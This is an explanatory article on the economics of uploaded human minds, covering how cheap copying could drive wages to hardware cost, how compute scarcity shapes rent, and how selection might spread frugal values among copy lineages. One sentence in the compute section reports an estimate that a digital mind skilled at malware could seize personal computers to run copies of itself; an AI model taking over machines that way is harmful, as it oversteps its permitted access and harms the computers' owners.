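# Competition among uploaded minds for scarce computing resources, and the fidelity of uploads

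## What an uploaded mind is, and three meanings of fidelity

An uploaded mind, or upload, is software that reproduces the brain processes of a particular person well enough to behave as that person would. It is also called a "brain emulation" or, in the later writing of the economist Robin Hanson, an "em". Nobody has uploaded a human being, but economists and philosophers have argued for more than thirty years about what would follow if somebody did, largely because software, unlike people, is easy to copy. Someone could make a million copies of an upload within a day if there were enough machines to run them. If there were too few machines, some minds would run and others would not. Which minds ran might depend on what they wanted and how close they had stayed to the people they came from.

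Because there are no uploads to observe, the proposed answers come from economic models, analogies with biology and software, and a few experiments on much simpler things that copy themselves.

### From a brain to a program

The usual proposal for uploading a mind is to scan a brain, model its small parts and run the model on a computer. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) suggests that these parts might be synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), whole cells or clusters of cells. A part is suitable if it has few internal states and few ways of affecting its neighbours, so that a researcher can write a rule for how its state changes when the neighbours act on it. Someone then takes a real brain apart, records every part with its state and connections, and combines the record with the rules in a computer. If the rules are good enough, the model should respond to a given input with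 the same sort of output as the original brain, though not identically in every detail.

Hanson expects such rules to exist because physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states survive small disturbances. He argues from general principles and grants that the rules may be hard to find.

Hanson compares uploading a mind to porting software. A programmer can move an old program to a new kind of computer without knowing how the program works, as long as she understands the language it uses. Writing a new program with the same abilities does require that knowledge, and is closer to artificial intelligence research. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson lists what porting a brain would take: cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a signal-processing model for every kind of brain cell. None was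 good enough at the time of the interview. The comparison makes the job sound a little easier than it is, because nerve cells have no equivalent of a programming language's manual.

The scan and the rules are largely separate problems. A forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, likens the scan to knowing the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. The weights are specific to one network, and they can't be used without the rules for running it.

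A program can imitate a person without being an upload. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which need only match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces those outputs through the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, and it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there was none. The diary simply holds far too little information to pin down the brain behind it. (Emulation of mouse and human brains is still at the proof-of-concept stage, on the same report's account.)

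Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person as the original. Biological theories of consciousness rule out a conscious upload, while functionalist theories allow one because they count only causal organisation. Even a conscious upload might be a new person. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) found that 54.2 per cent of about a thousand philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, while 27.5 per cent favoured survival. Competition for hardware depends on how uploads behave, so it can be studied without settling either question, but any judgement of whether the outcome is good probably depends on the answers.

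### What changes when a mind is software

A copied upload is an adult from its first moment. A human takes nine months of gestation and two or three decades to begin productive work, and costs 216,000 to 252,000 dollars to raise over the first eighteen years in the United States (Sotala 2012, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*). In Hanson's example, the copy of an uploaded contract lawyer already knows contract law because it starts with all her memories and habits. Its experiences then diverge from hers. All the copies descended from one upload, including copies of copies, form a lineage.

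An upload can be backed up in the same way it is copied. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a society of uploads, Hanson (2016) estimates that an upload could afford to save itself at least once every five minutes of its own experience. In an accident, it would then lose the time since its last save.

An upload could run faster by buying more computing power. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an upload stays roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. On that estimate, one upload at a thousand times human speed costs about as much as a thousand at human speed, so a lineage could run fewer copies faster for the same money. Small differences in speed would matter. Sotala points out that a mind running 10 per cent faster gains more than a month of extra thinking a year. He is more cautious than Hanson about how fast uploads could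 run. Computers have lately improved mostly by doing more things at once, which helps only with work that can be divided. If 95 per cent of a task can be divided among processors and the rest must run in sequence, no number of processors will make it more than twenty times faster. The brain does a great deal in parallel, so the limit for uploads may be high, but nobody knows what it is.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines an employer or a lineage saving an upload when it is doing its best work, starting a copy from that state whenever a short job comes in, and deleting the copy when the job is done to free the machine for the next one. Whether the copies would accept this depends on their values.

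All of this requires compute, meaning the processing, memory and energy needed to run a mind. An upload must own its compute, rent it or have somebody else pay for it. If the money runs out, the upload stops, although its saved file may survive and run again later. An upload might also steal compute. Sotala calculates that a digital mind with the skill of the best malware authors could seize enough personal computers to run 12,000 copies of itself. That figure assumes a mind that needs very little compute. At the much higher requirements he quotes for uploads, the same computers could not run even one upload at human speed.

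### Three meanings of fidelity

People who ask whether "faithful" uploads would prosper may mean any of three things by the word, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

*Emulation fidelity* is how much of the original brain's functioning the software reproduces. Hanson's 1994 essay describes a model that lacks it, the "proto-upload", which is nearly good enough but gets something important wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. He expects that most of these would go mad or attempt suicide. Zanichelli and colleagues separate the kind of model from its quality, so a program can meet the minimum conditions for being an emulation and still match the original brain badly.

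*Copying accuracy* is how exactly a copy matches the upload it was made from. Computers already copy ordinary files bit for bit, and Hanson assumes that the same will hold for minds, so that the lawyer's copy, unlike a parent's child, shares every memory and habit she had when she was copied.

*Lasting resemblance* is how far later versions of an upload keep the original person's values, abilities and kind of experience. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson supposes that within a few subjective centuries an upload would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones. He reasons by analogy with other complex systems, which adapt to one environment and then cope poorly with the next. No human mind has run for that long, so the number of centuries is a guess.

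Copying accuracy can be perfect while emulation fidelity is poor. If a proto-upload with dulled emotions is copied a million times without one wrong bit, every copy will have the same defect.

Even perfect emulation fidelity does not stop an upload from becoming a different person, because the capacity to change is part of what the software reproduces. A brain rewires itself as it learns, and at the full-emulation end of the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues draw up, the model also grows new connections and prunes old ones. An exact emulation of a thirty-year-old woman could therefore change as she could. After three subjective centuries her friends might not recognise her, and at a thousand times human speed three centuries take less than four months. A cruder model with frozen connections might keep her values longer, but it would never learn anything that lasts. Shulman suggests another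 way to keep values stable, which is to run each copy for a limited time and then return to the saved state, limiting the experience that could change it.

### Scarcity, subsistence and selection

Compute is scarce when people or uploads want to run more copies than the available machines can hold. This can happen even when machines are very cheap, because copying a file takes much less time than building a computer.

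In the short run, then, a shortage of machines limits the number of uploads. In Hanson's 1994 essay, the upload population grows as fast as factories can make new brains and bodies, if someone will pay for them. If copying took, say, an hour and every copy copied itself, one upload would become just over a million in twenty hours. Hanson later estimated that the whole upload economy would double every few weeks, based partly on how long factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment. If machines doubled every three weeks, twenty doublings would take sixty weeks, so copying would far outpace manufacturing even if these figures were somewhat off.

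In the long run, factories can catch up with demand, and the limit becomes the energy, matter and land that factories and machines use. Hanson once sketched an upload brain small enough for a body 7 millimetres tall, running about 260 times faster than a human and drawing about 16 watts. Billions might fit in one high-rise, but a billion would draw 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors, and all of it would end up as heat. In *The Age of Em*, uploads therefore spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, and cooling pipes fill around half the volume of their cities. Land becomes expensive too. Sotala quotes a 2008 article in which Hanson expected "astronomical rents" in cities this dense. These are engineering projections, and the details could easily be wrong, but any physical computer needs power and space. A shortage of machines would probably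 favour uploads who can get new ones early, while a shortage of these resources would probably favour those who get the most out of each watt.

Subsistence is the income that just covers the hardware, energy and upkeep an upload needs to keep running. Shulman describes these expenses as rented hardware, bandwidth and the like. An upload living on exactly this income could still have a pleasant virtual room and no pain, but it would have nothing left over, and a small rise in the price of compute could stop it from running.

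Selection is the rise in the share of types that gain resources or copies faster than others. Nobody has to intend it. Suppose lineages A and B multiply the compute they hold by *a* and *b* in each round of earning and copying. After *n* rounds, the ratio of A's holdings to B's is the starting ratio times (*a*/*b*)ⁿ. If A starts with 1 per cent of all compute and *a*/*b* is 1.1, A has 54 per cent after 50 rounds and more than 99 per cent after 100. B may have grown the whole time if total compute was growing, but if the total was fixed, B shrank and copies of it had to stop running.

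The arithmetic holds only if copies inherit the advantage. Hanson argues that values would pass from an upload to its copy much more reliably than from parent to child. Change over a long life complicates this, because it blurs the differences that selection acts on and also creates new ones.

### The debate and its assumptions

Most of the argument comes from four works. Hanson's 1994 essay argued that cheap copying would cause a population explosion among uploads and make the Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again, though he thought nearly everyone could still end up richer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) was more pessimistic, warning that unrestrained competition might remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. In 2010 Shulman shifted attention from single uploads to superorganisms, his term for groups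 of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) described in far more detail the society he had sketched in 1994.

All four sources assume that uploading works, that uploads act like the people they came from, and that copies are cheap, and their conclusions depend on these assumptions. If uploads behaved only vaguely like people, what economists know about human workers would be a poor guide to how uploads behave. If every copy needed a specially built machine, copying would be no faster than building those machines, and selection among uploads would be slower.

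Hanson also assumes that artificial intelligence written from scratch will still lag well behind humans when uploads arrive. In *The Age of Em*, he estimated from the pace of the field that it would be less than halfway to human ability by then. Progress since 2016 has made that estimate hard to rely on. The assumption matters because his scenario requires uploads' labour to still be in demand. In 1994 he conceded that many of his conclusions might no longer apply once human-level artificial intelligence ran on hardware at a competitive cost.

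## How copying drives pay down to the cost of hardware

*Down and Out in Nanoland*, a newsgroup post by Hanson (1990), gave an early version of the argument that most uploads would be poor. If people can copy themselves cheaply, some will, and their numbers can grow much faster than total wealth. Average wealth per copy then falls until most copies live at the edge of poverty. By this Hanson meant that an upload has most of its capital tied up in the hardware it runs on, and spends most of its time managing money to avoid going bankrupt and losing its mental state. He thought people who avoided copying could stay rich but would own a shrinking share of the economy, because copies would be the most productive investment. He ended by asking readers where the argument went wrong.

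The post has little on wages. The 1994 essay fills that gap with the example of the uploaded contract lawyer.

### The lawyer's decision

In Hanson's example, a lawyer is neutral about whether the world should contain more minds like hers, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. To keep the question simple, the original keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy starts from scratch. Hanson thinks the lawyer might agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living. She might expect that if the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it started with, covered some minimum standard of living.

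The copy may not need any starting money. If lawyers earn well above the minimum the original would accept, a lender can advance the price of a new brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still prefer its life to not existing. Suppose a lawyer earns $100,000 a year, and the copy needs $20,000 for a life the original would accept and $10,000 for loan repayments, leaving $70,000. The original has reason to keep making copies until the extra lawyers push pay down to $30,000. But another uploaded lawyer with the same loan might accept a life that costs $5,000. She would keep making copies until pay reached $15,000, and the first lawyer's copies could no longer find work on terms they would accept.

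The original may also enjoy her copies' company or resent their competition. Either feeling would change the income at which she stops making copies, but she would still stop at some income.

Most uploads might reject this reasoning altogether. Hanson needs only a few who accept it, because each of them can supply as many lawyers as the market will take. A human lawyer who works for almost nothing barely affects other lawyers' fees, since she can serve only so many clients. An upload with the same attitude could fill every vacancy in the profession. In a footnote Hanson explains that by "a few" he means enough uploads that they can't effectively conspire to keep wages high. A single willing upload might limit her own numbers, as a monopolist limits output, but with several rivals each gains by undercutting the others. Pay then falls to about the lowest wage that any one capable upload will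 accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their work even though there are now more lawyers than before, and a large share of the profession consists of copies of one person. (Hanson counts wages per unit of work done, so a very able upload can win the work at a higher hourly rate.)

Several obstacles would affect when pay falls to the cost of hardware more than whether it does. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. Copies of one person think alike, which may hurt them in creative trades, though in contract law a large supply of identical workers could make it easier to build a reputation. People also learn most of a job by working beside colleagues, and at first most of those colleagues would be humans working at human speed. In a trade that no upload has yet learned, investors would have to pay for the training,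 but they would have reason to whenever the wage exceeded an upload's minimum pay plus the cost of learning.

Hanson describes two limits at which wages could stop falling. They reach a "values limit" when almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. They reach a "subsistence limit" when a lower standard of living would cut an upload's productivity so much that it couldn't afford even that lower standard. He concedes that if values stayed as they are now, wages would reach the values limit first, because few people who would make productive uploads would work at subsistence. The copying in the lawyer example would therefore lower wages only to the lowest level such people would accept. For wages to fall to subsistence, Hanson's argument also requires selection for people who accept less.

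### What the wage has to cover

In an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson describes where the wage for each type of job settles once factories can make suitable computers quickly. In symbols, his description is

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *c*

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one upload, *T* is the cost of training an upload for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies, and *c* is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for that kind of work. The training cost has to be spread over a working life, so that every term is an amount per year.

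Suppose the hardware for each copy costs $1 a year and the training works out at $1 million a year. With ten trained copies, each must earn $100,000 a year to cover the training. With a million copies, the training adds only $1 to each copy's wage. Common jobs would therefore pay little more than the hardware costs, while a speciality that needs only a handful of workers could pay far more.

The last term is there because somebody has to be willing to train a rival. Two lineages that had already paid for their training could undercut each other until the wage covered only the hardware, and neither would get its money back. Anyone who foresaw this might not pay for the training. Hanson compares the problem to software, which companies sell for much more than the cost of one more copy to recover the cost of writing it. He suggests that some families of copies would decide centrally how many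 of them there should be. Shulman similarly argues that an improved upload that copied itself as much as it could would drive wages to subsistence and capture little of the value of its improvement. So pay can stay above the cost of hardware where a lineage controls its own numbers and has few rivals.

The equation gives the price of the work regardless of who owns the worker. Hanson told io9 that slavery would bring little profit at such wages, because a slave would produce barely more than the cost of its upkeep.

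### Who collects the rent

Copying also raises the cost of hardware. Shulman starts from a situation in which renting a computer costs less than a skilled upload can earn on it, so anyone who makes another copy keeps the difference as profit. Each new copy competes for jobs, which lowers wages, and for computers, which raises rents. Copying continues until wages and rents are equal. If the wage began at $100 and the rent at $10, they might meet at $40.

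The level at which wages and rents meet depends on how fast factories can build more machines. While the number of machines is fixed, new copies bidding for them can push rents up a long way. As factories deliver more machines, rents fall back towards the cost of building and powering one, more copies run, and wages fall further.

The rent goes to whoever owns the machine. During a shortage, the owner collects much more than the machine cost to build. Later, competition between manufacturers should remove most of that profit, and a growing share of the rent should go to the owners of things factories can't make, such as land and sources of energy. An upload can also be an owner. If it owned two machines, it could run on one and live off the rent from the other, however low wages fell.

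In his 1994 scenario, Hanson predicts both very low wages and very high incomes from property. People who never upload could stop working and still grow richer if they hold shares in the firms that lend to uploads and uploads spend a large enough part of their wages on repayments. He thinks lenders could get their money back if the law let them either refuse credit to any upload whose relatives had defaulted on purpose or lend to a family of copies as a whole.

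### Copies against output

Income per head can rise while population grows, if output grows faster. Hanson points out that this has happened for the last few centuries, and he expected the human economy would soon grow faster than people can have babies. Uploaded minds can be copied, so that limit on births does not apply to them.

If the number of uploads doubles every week and total output doubles every four weeks, then after four weeks there are sixteen times as many uploads but only twice as much output, so income per copy falls to one eighth of its starting level. After *t* weeks, income per copy is 2^(*t*/4) ÷ 2^*t* = 2^(−3*t*/4) times its starting level. An upload that began on $80,000 a year would earn $10,000 a year after four weeks, $1,250 after eight, and less than a dollar after twenty-two, even though total output would have grown about 45-fold by then.

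The doubling time for output is in line with Hanson's estimate for an upload economy. The weekly doubling of uploads is only an illustration. It would have to slow once new copies ran short of machines, and it would stop once income no longer covered the rent. The direction of the result depends only on whether output or the number of uploads grows faster.

Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" extends the comparison to the very long run. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of expansion at light speed, that volume would grow eightfold. A population that doubled once a century, which is extremely slow for uploads, would grow 1,024-fold in that time. Exponential growth at any steady rate eventually overtakes cubic growth.

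Better technology could get more out of each unit of matter, but probably not for ever. According to *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a population that keeps growing exponentially must end up poor on average. To avoid this, every lineage able to multiply would have to stop growing.

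### A formal model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, turned the argument into a standard growth model, meant to cover uploads and artificial intelligence alike. Output is

*Y* = *A* *L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ

where *A* is the general level of technology, *M* is ordinary computers, *K* is all other capital and *L* is labour. The new step is to write labour as *L* = *H* + *U*, human workers plus machines intelligent enough to replace them. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, while intelligent machines compete with them.

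When computers are expensive, nobody builds intelligent machines, so *U* is zero and the human wage rises with output per person. Eventually computers become cheap enough that a machine worker earns as much as an ordinary computer of the same price. From then on investors build both, and the wage must equal the rent on the hardware, as in the lawyer's story. That rent is the return owners require on a computer, which is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices are falling. The wage therefore falls as fast as computers get cheaper.

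Hanson made what he considered conservative assumptions that computer prices halve every two years, general technology grows by 1 per cent a year and human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year. In his model, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year without intelligent machines, doubling in sixteen years, and by 45 per cent a year with them, doubling in about eighteen months. With the machines, the wage still halves every two years, because the number of machine workers doubles roughly every ten months, faster than the economy.

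In a more realistic version of the model, computers take over jobs one type at a time. Each job makes the others more valuable, so human wages rise for a long time as machines spread, but can fall steeply once machines do most of the work. If this is right, two centuries of rising wages during automation are only weak evidence against the prediction.

Human wages can escape the fall if people insist on getting some services from real humans. If such services kept labour's share parameter at 0.05, down from 0.25, wages would keep rising with world output, and the economy would double in 27 months rather than 18. Uploads could hardly count on the same protection, since customers who pay extra for a human waiter would probably not do so for an upload. Even if wages collapsed, humans who owned a fixed fraction of all capital would see their incomes rise rapidly.

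The result depends partly on Hanson's assumptions. He takes the fall in computer prices as given and lets investors produce any kind of capital instantly, so the model has no shortage of machines. He also assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together, so doubling every input less than doubles output. He made this second assumption to keep growth from accelerating without limit, but later work on automation shows that wages are sensitive to it.

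### Finney's objection

Hanson's 1994 essay argues that although copying may lower uploads' income per head, uploads who copy themselves show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, as parents accept the expense of children. In *Re: Upload Economics*, a mailing-list message from 2000, the programmer Hal Finney objected that this doesn't follow, because each new copy lowers the wages of all the others. Every upload might prefer a world with a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to one with a million copies earning a thousand dollars each. Yet each might still agree to make one or two copies, perhaps because somebody pays for them, and together they would produce the world with lower wages.

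Hanson (2000) replied that this is a "pecuniary externality", a harm that works only through prices. When a new lawyer drives fees down by $10, other lawyers lose $10 and their clients save $10, so the lower price causes no net loss to society, and the new lawyer's work is a gain. He claimed that if society allows uploads, some redistribution would leave every creature, upload or not, better off.

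Two days later, in another message on upload economics, Hanson (2000) argued that some groups can lose from competition. In the simplest standard models, the winners gain more than the losers lose, so someone who knew how much each gained or lost could arrange transfers that benefited everyone. He admitted that such transfers typically don't happen, though taxes and court settlements sometimes bring them about. Without them, people could protect themselves by spreading their wealth across many kinds of assets.

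Hanson's reply is sound about totals, but Finney was complaining about the effect on the uploads who get copied, and he seems to be right about that. The clients' savings don't help the lawyers unless someone passes them on. A lineage that decides centrally how many copies to make can avoid hurting itself, but it can't stop a rival lineage from filling the market. Diversifying is also difficult for a copy that starts with a loan and no assets, unless the original gives it some. And making copies under these conditions doesn't show that uploads prefer the final outcome, because each lineage can gain from making one more copy even if all of them end up worse off.

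Finney also asked whether everyone would still become rich if uploads had equal weight in politics and in the sharing of wealth. Hanson answered that a suitable redistribution exists, but this doesn't settle the question. Humans could become very rich from the repayments of a huge number of uploads. If wealth were divided equally among all minds, however, each mind's share would shrink whenever copies multiplied faster than wealth.

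### The argument with James Hughes

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked Hanson's scenario in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) as a dismal utopia for an elite, and the two men then debated it by email. In the edited exchange, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hughes calls for governments to intervene with transfers from rich to poor, a guaranteed basic income and limits on copying.

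Hanson asked who the poor would be. Minds could be human or uploaded, rich or poor, and copied many times or few, which makes eight classes. The copies of a popular upload would be among the poorest minds in existence if counted individually, but as a lineage they might be among the most successful. Humans would have far higher incomes than uploads but would also cost far more to keep alive, so some might be poorer relative to their needs. Hanson had already noted in 1994 that taxing uploads to compensate humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if each copy were counted separately. Hughes at first answered that a transfer from "rich to poor" would be enough. He later agreed that deciding whether to treat a lineage as one very rich individual or a vast number of very poor ones was a serious problem, and he suggested a legislature with one chamber for personalities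 and another for bodies.

Hanson and Hughes agreed on much of the economics. Hanson argued that wages could stay far above the cost of making an upload only if governments prevented most potential uploads from existing. For example, employers with a fixed wage budget of $1 trillion a year could employ a trillion uploads at $1 each or a hundred billion at $10. Hughes accepted that such limits would reduce the number of uploads and didn't mind, because he thought people who don't yet exist have no rights. Hanson thought that lives worth living count for something even before they start, so he saw preventing them as a loss, though not necessarily a decisive one.

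Hanson and Hughes's practical dispute was over enforcement. Hanson imagined that the hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An upload called John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year, while running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies would presumably not report him. To stop this, inspectors might have to check every computer capable of running an upload efficiently. They would have to do so in every country, because one without the rule could attract the business. Hughes agreed that regulation would need global governance.

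Hanson guessed that regulation could raise upload wages to at most about ten times their unregulated level, say from $1 a year to $10. Hughes replied that people break every labour law and that the remedy is better enforcement, which technology could make cheap. As an example, he said that he broke the speed limit every day on his way to work and had received two tickets in ten years, but that trackers in every car could allow automatic fines.

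The factor of ten is a guess with no calculation behind it. Even if it is right, a wage of $10 a year, which is almost nothing to a human, would leave an upload whose hardware costs $1 a year with nine tenths of its income to spare. If governments could enforce such a wage, they could keep the uploads that exist well above subsistence, but there would be far fewer of them.

### What models of AI labour add

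Recent economic work on full automation examines how AI systems would affect human pay. An Epoch AI article considers artificial general intelligence, which it defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. The number of software workers could grow as fast as the supply of hardware, but land and energy could not, so each additional worker would eventually add less. The minimum cost of labour would then be the cost of the energy an AI system needs, which might be much less than the cost of keeping a human alive. The article estimates the chance that human wages fall below human subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125, though it presents both figures as guesses. Comparative advantage, the principle that even the less productive party gains from specialising and trading, might ensure that humans could find work, but not that the work would pay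 for their food.

In an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell asks which assumptions this conclusion needs. Suppose that robots replace workers perfectly and that doubling all labour and capital doubles output. Output can then take the form *AK* + *BL*, where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *A* and *B* measure how productive each is. A human's wage is *B*, however many robots there are. Adding robots is like adding people, and if equipment grows in proportion, nobody's work becomes less valuable. If output is instead the square root of *AK* + *BL*, so that returns diminish, the wage falls towards zero as the number of robots grows. Wages can also fall without diminishing returns if technology for factories that run without people improves much faster than technology that helps people work, because investors then move their capital into those factories.

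Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation near present conditions, since natural resources receive only a small share of income. The Epoch article's author replied in the comments that they had both set out nearly the same conditions, and that he found the conditions for very low wages fairly plausible. A world filled with uploads until energy and land ran short would be far from present conditions, so diminishing returns seem more likely there.

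In other models, the result depends on how easily machines can replace people. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, find that building more artificial labour lowers human labour income if it is a close enough substitute for human labour, and raises that income otherwise. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), labour's share of income starts to fall at a lower degree of substitutability than the wage does, so between those two points workers get a smaller share but higher pay. Neither way of keeping pay up is likely to help uploads competing with their own copies, because no substitute for the lawyer could be closer than another copy of her.

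The argument that partial automation raises wages applies even less well to uploads. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that further automation should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, even as labour's share of income falls. In their model, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker. Copying an upload adds a worker, so it lowers capital per worker unless investment keeps up.

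In the model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), computers can eventually do all economically valuable work, and a person's wage can't exceed the value of the compute needed to replicate what she does. Human wages stay above their level before the new technology on average, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. A human could live comfortably on such a wage, because she needs food rather than compute and may earn enough to buy a great deal of compute. An upload needs compute to live. If running an upload is the cheapest way to replicate a person's work, an upload doing that work earns just enough to pay for its own hardware. This holds even if wages buy a great many goods, because hardware rents would then be equally high.

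Pay for AI systems might fall to this floor more reliably than pay for uploads, since an owner can run an AI system without asking whether its life is worth living. Uploads could hold out for more, but only while they had no cheaper competitor. Restrepo quotes estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain. If an AI system could do a lawyer's work with a tenth of the compute that an uploaded lawyer needs, competition would lower the wage to about a tenth of the rent on the upload's hardware.

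## Which goals spread when copying is cheap

Wages in an upload economy would fall all the way to subsistence only if uploads' values changed, which Hanson expects. Uploads who think life is worth living even on very little would make more copies than others, the copies would share their attitude, and before long most uploads would descend from a few such people.

### Why copying speeds up selection

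Selection can also change the values of ordinary humans, if children take after their parents. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a North American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. Small groups like this could in time make up most of humanity. But modern economic growth has lasted only about a dozen human generations, and the world has been changing too fast for selection to keep up.

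Because a copy starts as an adult, a lineage of uploads could go through a dozen generations in a day if it could pay for the machines. Its values would also pass on more reliably than a human family's, since each copy starts with all the original's values. Children pick up many of their values from people other than their parents, which weakens selection. Hanson doubts that borrowed ideas could prevent selection indefinitely, because families may differ in how readily they adopt them.

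Investors could speed this process up further. The borrowers most likely to repay a loan are capable people who will work for little and adapt to odd conditions, so lenders would seek them out instead of waiting for less suitable lineages to fail. A lender could even experiment by repeatedly restarting an upload from the same saved state to find out what changes its values. Hanson mentions drugs and torture as possible methods but does not advocate them, and he suspects that people already vary enough to make them unnecessary.

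But exact copying creates no new variants. Once copies of the most willing uploads fill the economy, Hanson expects values to change only as fast as people's values shift with age or hardship. He claims that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, and suggests that an upload with a million copies might try even harder to be different. If so, copies would grow less like the original. Unless the lineage made its new copies from an old file, this would weaken the inheritance his argument needs.

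### How a small advantage adds up

Let *x* be a lineage's share of all compute, *g* the rate at which its holdings grow, and *ḡ* the average growth rate of everyone's holdings, weighted by size. The share changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*g* − *ḡ*)

so it rises whenever the lineage grows faster than average. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses this equation, which evolutionary game theorists call the replicator equation, to study how values spread.

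Suppose a lineage starts with 1 per cent of all compute and grows by 5 per cent a period, while everyone else grows by 4 per cent. In the first period, total compute grows by 4.01 per cent and the lineage's share rises by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The lineage holds as much compute as everyone else combined when (1.05/1.04)ⁿ = 99, after about 480 periods. By then its share is rising by a quarter of a percentage point each period, and after another 480 periods it holds 99 per cent.

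In a human economy that grew by 4 per cent a year, the faster lineage would take nearly five centuries to draw level with the slower ones, and few advantages last that long. An upload economy that doubled every three weeks would grow by 4 per cent in a little over a day, so the faster lineage would draw level in about nineteen months. In both economies, the slower lineages double their holdings about twenty-seven times before the faster one overtakes them. An advantage of one percentage point is small compared with the growth of the whole economy, and the faster lineage overtakes the others only if that advantage lasts.

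The equation doesn't explain why one lineage grows faster than another. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, complain that economists often use the equation without modelling any process that would produce it. For uploads, that process would be earning, saving and buying compute, so the next question is which values lead a lineage to do these well.

### What Hansson and Stuart proved

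Hanson bases his view of where selection leads partly on a theorem about human populations. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled a population whose size adjusts to its resources while natural selection acts on its members' preferences. They proved that in equilibrium everyone has the preferences with the highest biological fitness that resources allow, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People also save according to the "golden rule", which gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption.

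For example, suppose each generation inherits *k* machines, makes 20√*k* units of goods with them, and uses *k* of those units to replace the machines for its children. With 25 machines, it makes 100 units and consumes 75. With 225 machines, it makes 300 units but uses 225 for replacements, and again consumes 75. The golden rule is to hand on 100 machines, which leaves 100 units to consume. A generation that inherited 100 machines could consume more by handing on fewer, but would leave its descendants worse off. In the model, selection removes people who would do this, and those who remain act as if every later generation's welfare counted as much as their own.

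Even perfectly patient lineages discount future goods at the population's growth rate. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Rogers (1994) explains that this is because one extra birth now is a larger fraction of the population than one extra birth later, when there are more people. If an upload population doubled every three weeks, one copy now would count for as much as two copies three weeks later. A patient lineage would then turn down an investment that grew by only half in three weeks.

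Rogers also points out that Hansson and Stuart left out sexual reproduction. A parent passes only half her genes to a child, so in his model a benefit that arrives a generation late must be twice as large to be worth the wait. This implies a discount rate of about 2 per cent a year. An upload's copy inherits everything, which removes the factor of two, so in this respect the theorem fits uploads better than people.

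Hansson and Stuart's model also assumes that consumption maximises fitness. Collins, Baer and Weber (2016), in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, note that the model doesn't specify how people divide their resources between consuming and having children. Uploads could add copies by buying hardware, but usually not by buying a virtual villa. For them, the model's link between consumption and fitness would therefore hold only for spending that keeps copies running or makes them more productive.

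The theorem describes an equilibrium but not how long it takes to reach. Humans seem to be some way from it, since people in rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires, according to *Natural selection and saving* (Collins 2013).

### Hanson's forecast for uploads

Hanson treats a copy as an investment. He expects that, over many rounds of copying, the most common values will be those that bring a lineage the highest long-run return on its wealth, whether it spends that wealth on copies, new skills or even leisure.

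Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would pass up profitable copies and end up with a smaller share of both wealth and population. Uploads who copied themselves for pleasure would do well at first but could later fall behind. Suppose two lineages have equal wealth that returns 10 per cent a period, and each also runs some copies that earn nothing. The careful lineage spends 2 per cent of its wealth on these copies each period and reinvests 8 per cent. The compulsive one spends 8 per cent and reinvests 2 per cent. The compulsive lineage starts with four times as many such copies, but its wealth grows more slowly, and from the twenty-fifth period on the careful lineage has more. After a hundred periods the careful lineage has about 76 times as many.

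Hanson expects uploads to give up "frills" that add too little to long-term productivity, but to keep whatever rest or company makes them work better. He therefore does not expect them to become as poor as possible. He thinks the wish for children might be the hardest value to change. Having children would also be expensive, because adult copies can supply new perspectives more cheaply than a child can.

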